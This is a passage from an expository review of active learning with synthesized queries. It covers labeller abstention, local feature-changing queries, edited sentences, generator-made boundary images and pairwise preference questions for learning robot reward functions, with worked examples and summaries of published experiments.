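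The gain disappears if the labeller abstains equally often at every point around the boundary. In one of their examples, the labeller abstains 68 per cent of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so the abstentions don't help locate the threshold within that range, and the learner has to rely on the labels. People might well behave like this with blended digits, if everything from 0.35 to 0.65 on the line from a 5 to a 7 looks equally unreadable to them.

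The algorithm also needs fresh answers when it repeats a question. If one person always abstains on the same image, asking that person again shows the learner only whether they abstain, not a rate. Asking a different person each time would solve this, and the rate would then be the share of people who cannot label the image.

Other researchers treat abstention as a sign of what a particular labeller knows. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) and its later version, *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), deal with labellers who have a "knowledge blind spot" and abstain at a rate that isn't known beforehand. The learner picks its questions from a pool of existing examples. It narrows down the labeller's area of expertise and concentrates its questions there, and it can combine labels from several people with different expertise. In experiments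 with various rates of abstention, this method did better than random selection and ordinary active learning.

Yan and colleagues' learner moves towards examples that the labeller answers with "I don't know", while this one moves away from them. Moving away makes sense if another labeller can label those examples. If nobody can, a learner that avoids them saves questions but does not locate where the category becomes unclear.

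## Small changes to real examples

A learner that constructs its questions can also avoid unanswerable ones by making *local queries*, in which it changes a few features of a real example and asks for the new label. Awasthi and colleagues proposed this in response to Lang and Baum's experiment. They imagine a program that learns to predict a diagnosis from patient records. Some wholly invented records may look like gibberish to any doctor, but a doctor can more easily make sense of an existing record with a few changes. If the diagnosis is then different, at least one of the changed features matters.

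The definition covers examples made of yes-or-no features. The *Hamming distance* between two examples is the number of features on which they differ. A query is *r-local* if it lies within Hamming distance *r* of a real example that the learner has drawn. When *r* is 0, the learner has only its random labelled examples, and when *r* equals the number of features *n*, it can ask about any possible example. A message with 20 features has 20 neighbours at distance 1 and 1,350 within distance 3, out of about a million possible combinations.

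### One feature at a time

A learner can learn a parity function that depends on a hidden subset of the features by changing one feature of a real example at a time. Suppose there are five features, and the label is 1 when an odd number of features 1, 3 and 4 are present. The learner has one real example, 10110, with the label 1.

| Feature changed | Query | Label | Does the feature matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
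| 1 | 00110 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 11110 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 10010 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 10100 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 10111 | 1 | No |

The method also works when some labels are randomly wrong, which is known to make parity hard to learn from random examples alone. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, comparing an example with its altered copy gives the wrong result 18 per cent of the time. The learner can repeat the comparison on other real examples and take the majority result. This works even if repeating a question would return the same error, because each comparison uses new inputs.

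*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (Bary-Weisberg, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) uses single changes to learn *DNF formulas*, which are ORs of ANDs. These are the hidden lists of earlier sections, except that a list can also require a feature to be absent. Suppose a message is spam if it mentions a prize and asks for bank details, or if it is written in capitals and has an attachment. The learner starts with a real spam message that has a prize, bank details and a link. Removing the prize or the bank details makes it legitimate. Removing the link, adding capitals or adding an attachment makes no difference, so the list must be the prize and the bank details. This learner undoes each change before trying the next, whereas Angluin's keeps removing features until only those on the list remain.

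The method fails on a message that satisfies both lists, because no single change makes it legitimate. The learner then records an empty list, which would classify all mail as spam, and discards that list after checking it against a second set of real messages. So the learner needs some *evident* examples for each list, which satisfy only that list and can't be made to satisfy another by a single change. If at least one in *n* of the examples that satisfy each list is evident, the method works for any distribution of the data.

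Without queries, the same problem is at least as hard as learning *decision trees*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, where each answer leads to another question or to a label. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples under every distribution.

### Several features at once

Awasthi and colleagues' main results allow on the order of log *n* changes, which is about ten for a thousand features if the constant is 1. Their method treats the rule as a polynomial, a weighted sum of products of features. Suppose the rule is *f* = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the oracle returns the value of *f*. To find out whether x₁ and x₂ occur in a product together, the learner takes a real example, tries all four settings of those two features, and calculates

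f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = (3 + 2x₃) − 2x₃ − 2x₃ + 2x₃ = 3.

The same calculation for x₁ and x₃ gives 0, because no product contains both. The learner builds sets one feature at a time and keeps a set if the result is non-zero for a large enough share of real examples. It then fits a weight to each product it found. Testing a set of ten features takes 1,024 questions for each real example.

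The learner can ignore long products if the data are *locally α-smooth*, meaning that changing one feature never changes an example's probability by more than a factor of α. When α is 2, every feature is present in between a third and two-thirds of the examples, so a product of 20 features is non-zero in at most about 0.03 per cent of them. The condition also formalizes the hope behind local queries, that an input close to a natural one is itself fairly natural. When α is 2, ten changes can make an example at most about a thousand times rarer.

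Awasthi and colleagues proved three main results. In the table, O(log *n*) means at most a constant multiple of log *n*.

| Category | Distribution of the data | Changes allowed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with *t* terms | Locally α-smooth, for constant α | O(log *n* + log *t*) | Polynomial |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Independent features, none almost always present or absent | O(log *n*) | Polynomial |
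| DNF formulas of polynomial size | Every combination equally likely | O(log *n*) | n^O(log log n) |

The first result covers decision trees whose depth is at most on the order of log *n*. For DNF formulas, a simple method without queries takes time n^O(log n). If *n* is 1,000 and all the constants are 1, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10¹⁰ for the method with local queries.

Real data can easily violate the smoothness condition. If the word "prize" occurs in 1 per cent of messages, α has to be at least 99, and α appears in the exponent of the bound on the running time for polynomials. If some combination of features never occurs, as with an impossible patient, no finite α is large enough and the theorem does not apply.

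### What more changes can reveal

Allowing more changes gives the learner strictly more power if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Awasthi and colleagues prove this with labels that depend on a secret key and look random to anyone without it. Each input has a partner that differs from it only in the first feature. Whether the partners have the same label reveals one bit of the key, and the other features determine which bit. A learner that can change one feature compares partners until it has the whole key, which takes on the order of *n* log *n* random examples. A learner without queries would almost never see both partners. Awasthi and colleagues say that essentially the same argument shows that *r* + 1 changes are more powerful than *r*.

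Unrestricted queries are even more powerful. In another construction, the labels of the *n* inputs with exactly one feature present together reveal the key. A random example with 100 features has about 50 of them present, so the learner would have to change about 49 features to reach one of those inputs.

### Questions with predictable answers

These rules exist only to show that the models differ. For many more familiar categories, Bary-Weisberg and colleagues prove that local queries do not help at all if the learner must succeed on every possible distribution. Suppose each example has ten underlying features, each recorded 100 times for a total of 1,000, and the learner may change up to 99 of them. It cannot change every copy of any feature, so every altered example contains copies that disagree. The rule can label all such examples "yes", so the learner knows the answer before it asks.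 A learner that can still learn this rule could therefore learn the original ten-feature version from random examples alone.

With more copies, the argument covers queries that make up to n^0.99 changes to a real example. It applies to DNF formulas, intersections of halfspaces and finite automata. Automata can be learned with unrestricted membership queries. Under several cryptographic assumptions, though, learning them from random examples is hard, and it stays hard when the learner can also make queries with up to n^0.99 changes.

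For decision trees, the proof uses fewer copies. If the learner may change two features, the data contain five copies of each feature, and the rule takes a majority vote among them. Two changes cannot change the majority of five identical copies, so an altered example always has the same label as the original. So no constant number of changes helps with decision trees when the distribution is arbitrary. This limitation matters if decision trees are hard to learn from random examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that they are, assuming that no algorithm can solve a certain lattice problem from cryptography much faster than existing ones.

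The positive results for decision trees still hold, because copies that always agree violate local smoothness. Which result is the better guide depends on the data. Neighbouring pixels in an image often have the same value, so they are more like copies than independent features.

Awasthi and colleagues found a similar limit for agnostic learners, which do not assume that any rule in their class fits the labels. Queries within a constant number *k* of changes from a random example do not let such a learner learn any class that it could not learn from random examples alone, even if every combination of features is equally likely. The proof uses an error-correcting code to turn each example into a longer string, so that any two coded examples differ in at least 2*k* + 1 places. All other strings get coin-toss labels. A query within *k* changes of a coded example then returns either a label the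 learner already has or a coin toss, both of which the learner could have produced without the query.

### Editing sentences

These theorems treat an example as a list of features, but a person has to see the message itself. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, point out that a list of features can match several messages or none. A classifier that only records which words occur cannot distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man", and many sets of words don't form a sentence at all. Zarecki and Markovitch therefore edit the sentence itself and calculate its features afterwards.

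The program finds ten possible replacements for every noun, verb and adjective in a real sentence. These are the closest words according to a model that groups words by meaning and grammatical role. The program then uses a parser to discard replacements that would change the sentence's structure. A sentence with six replaceable words has up to 60 one-word edits.

The program scores these edits by how uncertain the current classifier is about the resulting sentence. The simpler version, hill climbing, keeps making edits that raise the score, about four on average. Another version, beam search, follows several promising sentences at once. The edits can change the label, as when "boring" becomes "fascinating" in a sentence about Star Wars. Searching for uncertainty produced more label changes than making the same kind of edits at random.

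Zarecki and Markovitch tested the method on five collections of sentences, three about positive and negative opinions, one about subjective and objective statements, and one about hate speech. Each run started with only ten labelled sentences. In each round the program generated 20 new ones and requested labels for the five it was least sure of. Averaged over 20 runs, both search methods worked better than random edits or replacing words with synonyms. On some collections they did about as well as labelling randomly chosen real sentences. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a learner with a pool of real sentences could have used uncertainty sampling to choose among them.

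The oracle in these runs was a classifier trained on the whole collection, which was 86 to 95 per cent accurate on real sentences. To check it, Zarecki and Markovitch had people label 100 generated sentences for each collection. The classifier's accuracy on these was within two percentage points of its accuracy on real sentences. This is good evidence that people could label the edited sentences, because the classifier would have matched only about half of random answers.

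In a separate test, university students judged whether sentences were fully comprehensible. They accepted 96 per cent of the real sentences, 95 per cent of the edited ones and 21 per cent of those from a neural text generator. Each group contained 500 sentences, and the students judged every sentence twice.

The human checks leave some doubt about what happens later in learning. A classifier trained on ten sentences has a very rough boundary, so it will be unsure about many sentences that people find easy. As it improves, the sentences it asks about should become more like those that people disagree on. Zarecki and Markovitch do not report how often two people labeled the same sentence differently, and nobody answered questions while the program was learning.

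### Marking words instead of changing them

In the thesis *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries*, Bary (2015) argued that researchers had drawn too broad a conclusion from Lang and Baum's experiment. Bary quotes Lang and Baum's description of their procedure, which differs from later accounts. They expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for one flashed image after another, so they let each person scan through the blends with a mouse and click on an image "right at the edge of recognizability". So the inconsistency that Angluin and colleagues describe was probably about where the edge lay.

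The query learner did worse than the later accounts suggest. Three methods that learned from additional real examples beat it. So did a hyperplane that used no human answers and simply crossed the line between the two starting images at its midpoint, at right angles. Only a randomly oriented hyperplane through the same midpoint did worse. People's answers had evidently given the learner a poor direction for its boundary, which errors in closely spaced boundary points could cause.

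Bary objected that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that other questions would suit people better. The query learner also made no use of further real examples. Both objections seem fair, but neither rules out local queries, which require only a label.

Bary's own experiment used an existing collection of tweets, 8,439 for training and 4,701 for testing, rather than asking people to label altered examples. Crowdworkers had labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral and marked the words and phrases that expressed a positive or negative feeling. Bary reasoned that these marks supply much the same information as a single-change query, which tests whether a feature affects the label.

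Removing rare words left a vocabulary of 3,182 words, and the marks narrowed it to 1,391. A simple classifier that used only the marked words did better on the test tweets than one that used the full vocabulary, at every size of training set. With a tenth of the training data, 77 per cent of the tweets it called positive were positive. The full-vocabulary classifier reached 71 per cent with all the data, having picked up accidental clues such as the names "nick" and "justin". Automatic methods that chose the same number of words helped less, so the gain came from people's choices and not just from having fewer words.

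The experiment shows that people can supply useful information beyond a label. But marking a word in a real tweet is different from deciding what the tweet would mean without it. For example, someone might mark "good" in "not good", but deleting it would leave an incomplete sentence rather than a positive one.

### Too far or not far enough

A small change to a real example makes a useful query only if the result is still natural and the learner could not have predicted its label. Even one change can make an example unnatural. Changing "female" to "male" in the record of a pregnant patient produces the impossible case that Lewis and Catlett described. In text, changing one word of "The phone broke within a week, which was awful" gives "The phone broke within a week, which was wonderful". Anyone can read the new sentence, but one person may call it sarcastic and another positive.

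Small errors also add up over several edits. In one failed example from Zarecki and Markovitch, "as expected" became "as forecasted" and then "as preprogrammed", producing "Da Vinci Code sucked, as preprogrammed." Each replacement was close to the word before it, but "preprogrammed" has little to do with "expected". Nobody would write this sentence, but its opinion is still obvious, so it would probably get a correct label.

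Some programs try to fool text classifiers by replacing a few words in a sentence, which is supposed to leave its meaning the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people rated whether the meaning had been preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for another, well below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. A learner therefore cannot safely assume that a lightly edited sentence keeps its label, so it has a reason to ask a person, unless the edit has also made the label unclear.

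Images more often have the opposite problem, where small changes make too little difference. The 5 and the 7 in the earlier averaging example differ on 60 of their 256 pixels. For an image of that size, log₂ *n* is 8, and a 5 with eight changed pixels usually still looks like a 5, so its label tells the learner almost nothing new. Reaching the midpoint between the two digits takes 30 changes, and the result may be one of the blends that people could not read. Changing larger parts, such as whole strokes, would take fewer steps, but somebody would first have to define those parts.

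The permitted distance also matters when a classifier must withstand deliberate changes, such as a spammer's edits. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) requires the classifier to be correct on every input within a given distance of a real example. For many categories, no method succeeds under every distribution if the learner's queries cannot reach as far as the spammer's edits, but such methods exist if both have the same reach.

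An oracle could help by finding the boundary itself. In one model in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025), the oracle responds with the nearest example that has a different label, however far away it is. Even with this help, a learner may need at least 262,143 answers in the worst case to learn a *decision list* with 20 features. A decision list is an ordered set of if-then rules where the first one that applies gives the label.

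## Questions made by image and text generators

A local query stays realistic because it stays close to one real example. A *generator*, a program trained to produce new examples that resemble real ones, lets the learner move much further from that example. The generator's output should still look like a digit or a sentence after a large change to its input, so the learner can search everything the generator can produce.

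### Searching the code instead of the pixels

Zhu and Bento used a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z*, here called the image's *code*, into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Training requires many real images but no labels.

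The learner then searches for a code whose image lies on the classifier's current boundary. It solves

min over *z* of |W·φ(G(z)) + b|

where φ turns an image into features, and W and b are the classifier's weights and offset. The sum inside the bars is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a value near zero means that the classifier can barely decide. The program calculates how a small change to each number in the code would affect the sum, moves the code so that the sum gets closer to zero, and repeats.

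A search that changed the pixels directly could reach zero through small, scattered changes that mean nothing to people, as happened with many of Golan and colleagues' images. Searching the code rules out most of these changes, because the generator can't produce them. On Dasgupta's circle, for example, a generator could take an angle *z* as its code and return the point (cos *z*, sin *z*). The midpoint between the points at 0° and 90° is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle. The midpoint between their codes is 45°, which gives (0.71, 0.71), a point on the circle. If the classifier's sum is *x* − *y*, both midpoints lie on its boundary, but only the second looks like real data.

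This protection is weakest between two categories. A small change in the code makes a small change in the image, so a generator that can produce both 5s and 7s must also produce shapes in between, even if nobody writes them. Suppose the real data on the circle have a gap between 40° and 50°. The generator still returns a point for 45°, and a search for the boundary between the two groups leads into that gap.

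### Fives, sevens, cats and dogs

Zhu and Bento's full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the generator on all the unlabelled images.
2. Label 50 real images picked at random and train a classifier on them.
3. Search for codes whose images lie near the classifier's boundary, restarting the search from time to time to find different ones.
4. Ask people to label ten of these images.
5. Retrain the classifier and return to step 3 until the labelling budget runs out.

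For the 5s and 7s, the learners trained on one collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, and were tested on another, USPS. A simple linear classifier trained on all 11,000 labelled images got 70.44 per cent of the test digits right. The query learner did better with about 350 labels, most of them for generated images, and it also beat a learner that picked real images near the boundary. An appendix gives the query learner's accuracy with 250 labels as 76.42 per cent.

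Full supervision was a weak benchmark, because 70 per cent is a poor score for telling 5s from 7s. Linear classifiers do far better when the training and test digits come from the same collection. In that setting, the query learner's accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suggested that the boundary had stopped moving much, so the learner kept generating nearly identical images beside it, and these biased the classifier. A learner that selects from a pool eventually uses up the examples closest to the boundary and has to choose others farther away. In the test on USPS digits, adding a round of random real images after every five rounds of generated ones worked better than using either kind alone.

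Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, repeated the test on 5s and 7s with a better generator. The method started well, but after about 350 labels its accuracy dropped towards that of random selection. They attributed the drop to unreliable labels, because the images had become so hard to identify. Both explanations could be true, since a learner that stays beside the boundary gets images that are both alike and ambiguous. Having a reliable program label the same images would have separated the two effects, but neither team reports doing this.

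Small colour photographs were harder to label. Zhu and Bento hoped to improve a classifier with cat-like dogs and dog-like cats, but their labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated animals. They switched to cars and horses, which have very different outlines, and asked the labellers to label only the images they could distinguish. Mayer and Timofte found the car and horse images very difficult to label reliably even with a newer generator. The method did clearly worse than random selection, and they stopped after 400 labels because the work was so tedious.

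### Marking a change in a row of images

The learner in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (Huijser and van Gemert, 2017) instead shows a row of generated images and asks where the class changes. The row might start with a clear 0 and end with a clear 8.

To construct the row, the learner first converts all the real images into codes and picks the one it is least sure about. It draws a straight line through that code, at right angles to its estimate of the boundary, and generates images at regular intervals along the line. The person marks the change and also labels the image the learner picked. The learner then chooses the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

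L = ½ · average of max(0, 1 − y(w·z + b)) + ½ · average of (w·z + b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first average is over the labelled images, with *y* equal to 1 for one class and −1 for the other. It penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second average is over the marked points and is zero only if the boundary passes through all of them. The last term keeps the weights small. The learner still needs the labels, because without them it could make the second and third terms zero by setting *w* and *b* to zero, which would not separate anything.

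Most of the tests used a program as the oracle. This program was a classifier trained on all the labels, so it could calculate exactly where each row crossed the classifier's boundary. In a separate test, ten people each marked the same ten rows for each of three tasks. The last three columns of the table give the learner's average accuracy, in per cent, over 150 questions answered by the program.

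| Task | Rows with no visible change | Spread of people's marks | Labels only | Labels and exact marks | Labels and noisy marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 2 of 10 | 4 images | 96.1 | 97.3 | 96.1 (noise of 4 images) |
| Street-number 0 or 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 image | 79.4 | 82.7 | 82.3 (noise of 1 image) |
| Shoe or handbag | 5 of 10 | 9 images | 95.4 | 96.9 | 95.3 (noise of 5 images) |

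Exact marks helped in all three tasks. When Huijser and van Gemert tested marks with about as much noise as people's marks contained, most of the advantage remained for street numbers, but it disappeared for handwritten digits. For shoes and handbags, it was gone by five images of noise, the most they tested, and people's marks varied by nine images. They describe the method as robust to noise of up to about four images, but at that level its scores on both digit tasks only equal those for ordinary labels.

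They also ran the learner with human answers, though only for the first ten questions. Average accuracy rose from 85 to 88 per cent on handwritten digits. On the other two tasks it rose by about one percentage point, which could have been chance.

These comparisons count a whole row as one question. Huijser and van Gemert accept that marking a row may not be faster than labelling an image, and say the method suits work that is paid by the task. When Mayer and Timofte tried it on 5s and 7s, each marked row labelled 11 generated images, so 500 rows gave 5,500 labels. The method still did worse than all the others they tested. They add that with more than two classes a row may cross several boundaries, which would make it much harder to mark.

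### What the mark measures

This method closely resembles the way people scanned Lang and Baum's blends for the edge in 1992, though Huijser and van Gemert present it as a new kind of active learning. The main differences were in how the learner made the images and used the answers. It made images with a generator instead of averaging pixels. Each row passed through a different real image, whereas Baum's algorithm took its boundary points close together. The new learner could also fit a boundary between inconsistent marks, and people could report that they saw no change.

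Marking a row replaces bisection's sequence of forced choices, most of which may be guesses, with a single mark. If several people mark the same row, the spread of their marks shows how vague the boundary is. But if everything between 0.35 and 0.65 on the way from a 5 to a 7 looks equally like both, the person still has to put the mark somewhere in that band, and the learner still treats it as a point on the boundary. The mark shows roughly where the category becomes unclear, but it doesn't make the category any clearer.

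Huijser and van Gemert noticed that when two classes are far apart, many neighbouring images in the row look alike, and people can't tell exactly where the change happens. They suggested having people mark both edges of this unclear stretch instead, but did not test the idea. Two marks, for example at 0.35 and 0.65, would show the learner which images have no clear label, much as Frazier and colleagues' panel of experts does by refusing to answer.

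A mark's position also depends on the generator. People agreed most on rows with clear images and a sudden change, but the generator's path can make a row change suddenly even when the category is vague. Hu and colleagues saw this kind of effect in their series from duck to rabbit. One setting controls how strongly the text description steers the image. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 made people switch from "duck" to "rabbit" much more abruptly, although their idea of a duck had not changed. In a second series, from elephant to rabbit, the switch became less abrupt again at the highest settings.

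### Letting people reject the question

In *Thinking Outside the Pool*, Yu and Grauman (2019) asked people to compare two generated images instead of naming a category. The question might be which of two faces is smiling more, or which of two shoes looks more comfortable. The first question can have a clear answer even if neither face is definitely smiling.

Their learner gives each image a score *v* for the attribute and estimates the probability that image *i* shows more of it than image *j* as 1/(1 + e^(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))). A second network learns to choose codes for pairs that the learner gets wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Workers could also vote to discard a pair as illegible, and they discarded 17 per cent of the pairs.

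Yu and Grauman considered this low enough to make such questions practical. But the images were only 64 pixels wide and showed faces or shoes from a catalogue, which vary much less than photographs in general. The figure may also understate how many pairs were useless, because the experiments used only labels with high agreement or confidence.

The remaining answers were useful. Yu and Grauman compared a learner trained only on real pairs with one trained on the same number of labels, half of them for generated pairs. The second was more accurate on 12 of the 18 attributes, equally accurate on two and less accurate on four. Its worst result was for open mouths, where it was 79.2 per cent accurate and the first learner 87.5 per cent. Yu and Grauman attributed this to the generator, so pairs that people find clear can still be poor training data.

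A generator that takes the attributes as input can sometimes supply the label itself. In another test, the learner had all the real pairs and an equal number of generated ones, and it labeled the generated pairs from the settings that produced them. No person looked at these pairs, yet accuracy improved on all ten shoe attributes and six of the eight face attributes.

Those settings are not always reliable. Kappiyath, Silpa and Sumitra (2019), in *Disentanglement based Active Learning*, used a generator whose code includes an intended class, and checked by eye how often the image matched it. On a collection of clothing pictures, only 18.5 per cent of the intended shirts and 37.6 per cent of the intended pullovers matched. Their learner therefore accepts the intended class only if the classifier agrees with it, and otherwise asks a person. If the classifier agrees with an intended class that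 is wrong, the false label goes into the training data. The learner rechecks these automatic labels in every round, so it may catch the error once the classifier has improved.

### Replacing the question with a real example

Mayer and Timofte's own method uses the generator only to help choose which real image to label. It searches for a code whose image has high *entropy*, which is −Σ *p* log *p* over the classifier's probabilities *p* for each class and is greatest when all classes are equally likely. It then finds the most similar real image in the pool and asks people to label that instead of the generated one.

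The program finds the match by reducing each image to 50 numbers and picking the real image whose numbers are closest to those of the generated image. On 5s and 7s, these matches had 63 per cent higher entropy on average than random images, so some of the generated image's ambiguity carried over. The learner reached 98.5 per cent accuracy with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500. The method beat random selection in eight of ten tests. The labels came with the data sets, so the tests did not show whether people could label the matches.

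One of the two failures was in recognising whether a person wore glasses. The generator could produce a face with glasses that the classifier was unsure about, and the search would return a very similar face without them. The 50 numbers described the whole face, but the classifier was unsure about only one small part of it. The other failure involved ten classes of small photographs, where the pool was probably too small for good training and close matches.

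This method gives up the main advantage of query synthesis, because it can't ask about a point unless a real example is nearby, but it is faster. Ordinary uncertainty sampling has to run the classifier on the whole pool in every round, which took about 53 minutes for 16 million images. Generating and matching took 44 seconds, after about 25 hours of training the generator. Zarecki and Markovitch had also argued that pools can be too large to search, such as when looking for tweets on one subject among everything on Twitter.

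### Film reviews of four words

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, compared generated sentences with their nearest real matches. They describe their work as the first successful use of query synthesis for text, although Zarecki and Markovitch had published their edited sentences a year earlier.

The experiment used a *variational autoencoder*, which learns to turn a sentence into a code of 50 numbers and a code back into a sentence. The learner started with two labelled phrases, "good movie" and "bad movie". It used bisection to find a point near the boundary between positive and negative codes, moved along the boundary to choose more points, and turned each point into a sentence. An alternative method showed the real sentence whose code was nearest to the chosen point, from a pool of 1.2 million. The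 annotator could skip sentences that were neutral or made no sense, and didn't know which method had produced each sentence.

| Sentences shown | Skipped | Median time per sentence | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, in varied directions along the boundary | 28.1% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words |
| Generated, step by step in one direction | 20.9% | 1.9 seconds | 5 words |
| Nearest real sentence, varied directions | 34.2% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |
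| Nearest real sentence, one direction | 35.8% | 4.1 seconds | 10 words |
| Real, chosen by uncertainty sampling | 39.0% | 4.2 seconds | 10 words |
| Real, chosen at random | 36.8% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |

After 500 questions, the nearest real sentences had produced the best classifiers. The generated sentences produced better classifiers for the same labeling time, but mostly because they were shorter, since the time per word was only slightly lower. Schumann was the only annotator, so the experiment can't show whether people would agree on the labels.

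The low skip rates may not overturn the 1992 result, because many of the questions were easy for people. The published examples include "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess", which a human reader can easily classify as praise or criticism, though a classifier that starts from two phrases may well be unsure about them. About half of the questions also repeated real sentences, since only 41 per cent of the labelled sentences from the first method and 51 per cent from the second were absent from the pool.

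One example that the annotator skipped began "the plot is" and ended with a marker for an unknown word, where a word such as "gripping" or "dull" would normally go. Schumann and Rehbein took this as a sign that the point was close to the boundary. If so, the generator rendered an undecided opinion by omitting the opinion word, which made the sentence impossible to label.

The sentence a person reads may also not match the code the learner chose. When Schumann and Rehbein turned generated sentences back into codes, the new codes differed from the original ones. Training on the new codes worked better, probably because the test sentences had gone through the same conversion.

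### Sharp images of ambiguous things

Image generators now rarely produce unrecognisable cats and dogs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites several studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling generated content from real. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, the study of facial expressions, credits *diffusion models* with solving the problem of unnatural test images. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears.

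Wei and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards a classifier's boundary by adding a correction at each step. The correction nudges the image towards equal probabilities for two chosen digits, say 3 and 5, while the diffusion model pulls it towards something that looks handwritten. The model that screened out unreadable images also supplied a second correction, which made the generator less likely to produce them.

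They used similar methods to make pictures of nine classes of animals. People disagreed about these more often than about the digits, especially when an image fell between a bird and a monkey, a crab and an insect, or a frog and a turtle.

A picture of something halfway between a frog and a turtle can be sharp, with natural light and skin, and still have no correct label. Better generators remove noise, blur and double outlines, but the learner searches for images that fit two categories equally well, and a better generator makes those more convincing too. Realism may even make bad answers harder to detect. People are likely to skip a grey tangle, but they may feel able to name a detailed animal, and one may call it a frog and the next a turtle.

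A classifier can still learn from people's labels for such images. When Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on people's answers to boundary images as well as on ordinary digits, the classifiers became about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's answers to other boundary images. Their accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, but there was little room to improve, since they had already learned from tens of thousands of labelled digits and most got at least 97 per cent right. The labels might still improve accuracy on ordinary digits for a learner that starts with only 50 labels, as Zhu and Bento's did.

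Wei and colleagues also tried a short version of the full loop with 18 people. Each person labelled about 500 images, and the researchers adapted a classifier to that person's answers. They then used the adapted classifiers to guide the generation of new images meant to make particular pairs of people disagree, without either answer having to be wrong. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by only about three percentage points, but when a pair did split, each person chose the digit predicted for them about 12 percentage points more often than before.

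People give similar answers about some strange images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people judged images generated with the help of image classifiers, some easy to recognise and others ambiguous or hard to describe. Four classifiers agreed with people's choices between two categories only 49 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Other people's answers to the same image predicted a person's choice about 85 per cent of the time. Questions like these would be useful to a learner, because people largely agree on the answer and the classifier can't yet predict it. The learner can't identify them in advance from the realism of an image or the classifier's uncertainty, so it has to show the same image to several people.

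## Asking people to judge invented robot behaviour

A learner can also invent a course of action, such as a few seconds of driving, and ask a person to rate it or to choose between two. If a simulator keeps each motion physically possible, the person rarely sees anything as unreadable as a blended digit. But someone can understand both options and still have no preference, and one popular method of choosing questions can lead the learner to such pairs.

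### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error to maximise a *reward function*, which assigns a number to whatever the robot does. Few people could write down such a function for driving. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people also struggle to demonstrate some motions, such as those of an arm with many joints, and to score a single manoeuvre. They therefore ask people to compare two *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions. The learner describes each trajectory by a few features, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates the probabilities after each answer.

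The update needs a model of how people choose. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard one, in which a person picks the first trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards the person would give the first and second trajectories. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be cautious or in a hurry. A cautious passenger would give the slower of two drives 2 points more than the faster one, and a hurried passenger would give it 2 points less. A cautious passenger then picks the slower drive 88 per cent of the time, and a hurried one picks it 12 per cent of the time. If the passenger picks the slower drive, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

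If people always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, each comparison would be a membership query about a halfspace through the origin. The query point would be the difference between the two trajectories' features, and the answer would show whether the weighted sum of those differences is positive or negative. A tiny difference would then be as useful as a large one in the same direction.

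Sadigh and colleagues synthesize both trajectories. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes this as a continuous search for the pair with the most useful answer. In the driving simulation that Bıyık and colleagues used, a trajectory consists of five settings of the steering and acceleration, so 20 numbers describe a pair. Any choice of these numbers gives a motion that the simulated car could make, much as searching a generator's codes gives images that the generator can produce. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not synthesize them.

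### 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Bisection would split this range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell the two motions apart.

Sadigh and colleagues used a criterion called *volume removal*. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The learner looks for the question with the largest expected shortfall.

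Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with their choice model, no question scores higher than one that shows the same trajectory twice. Whatever weights a person has, they pick each copy with probability ½, so either answer halves the probability of every set of weights. The total then falls short of 1 by ½, the most that a two-option question can achieve on average. But the learner then scales the probabilities back up to a total of 1, which returns them all to their original values.

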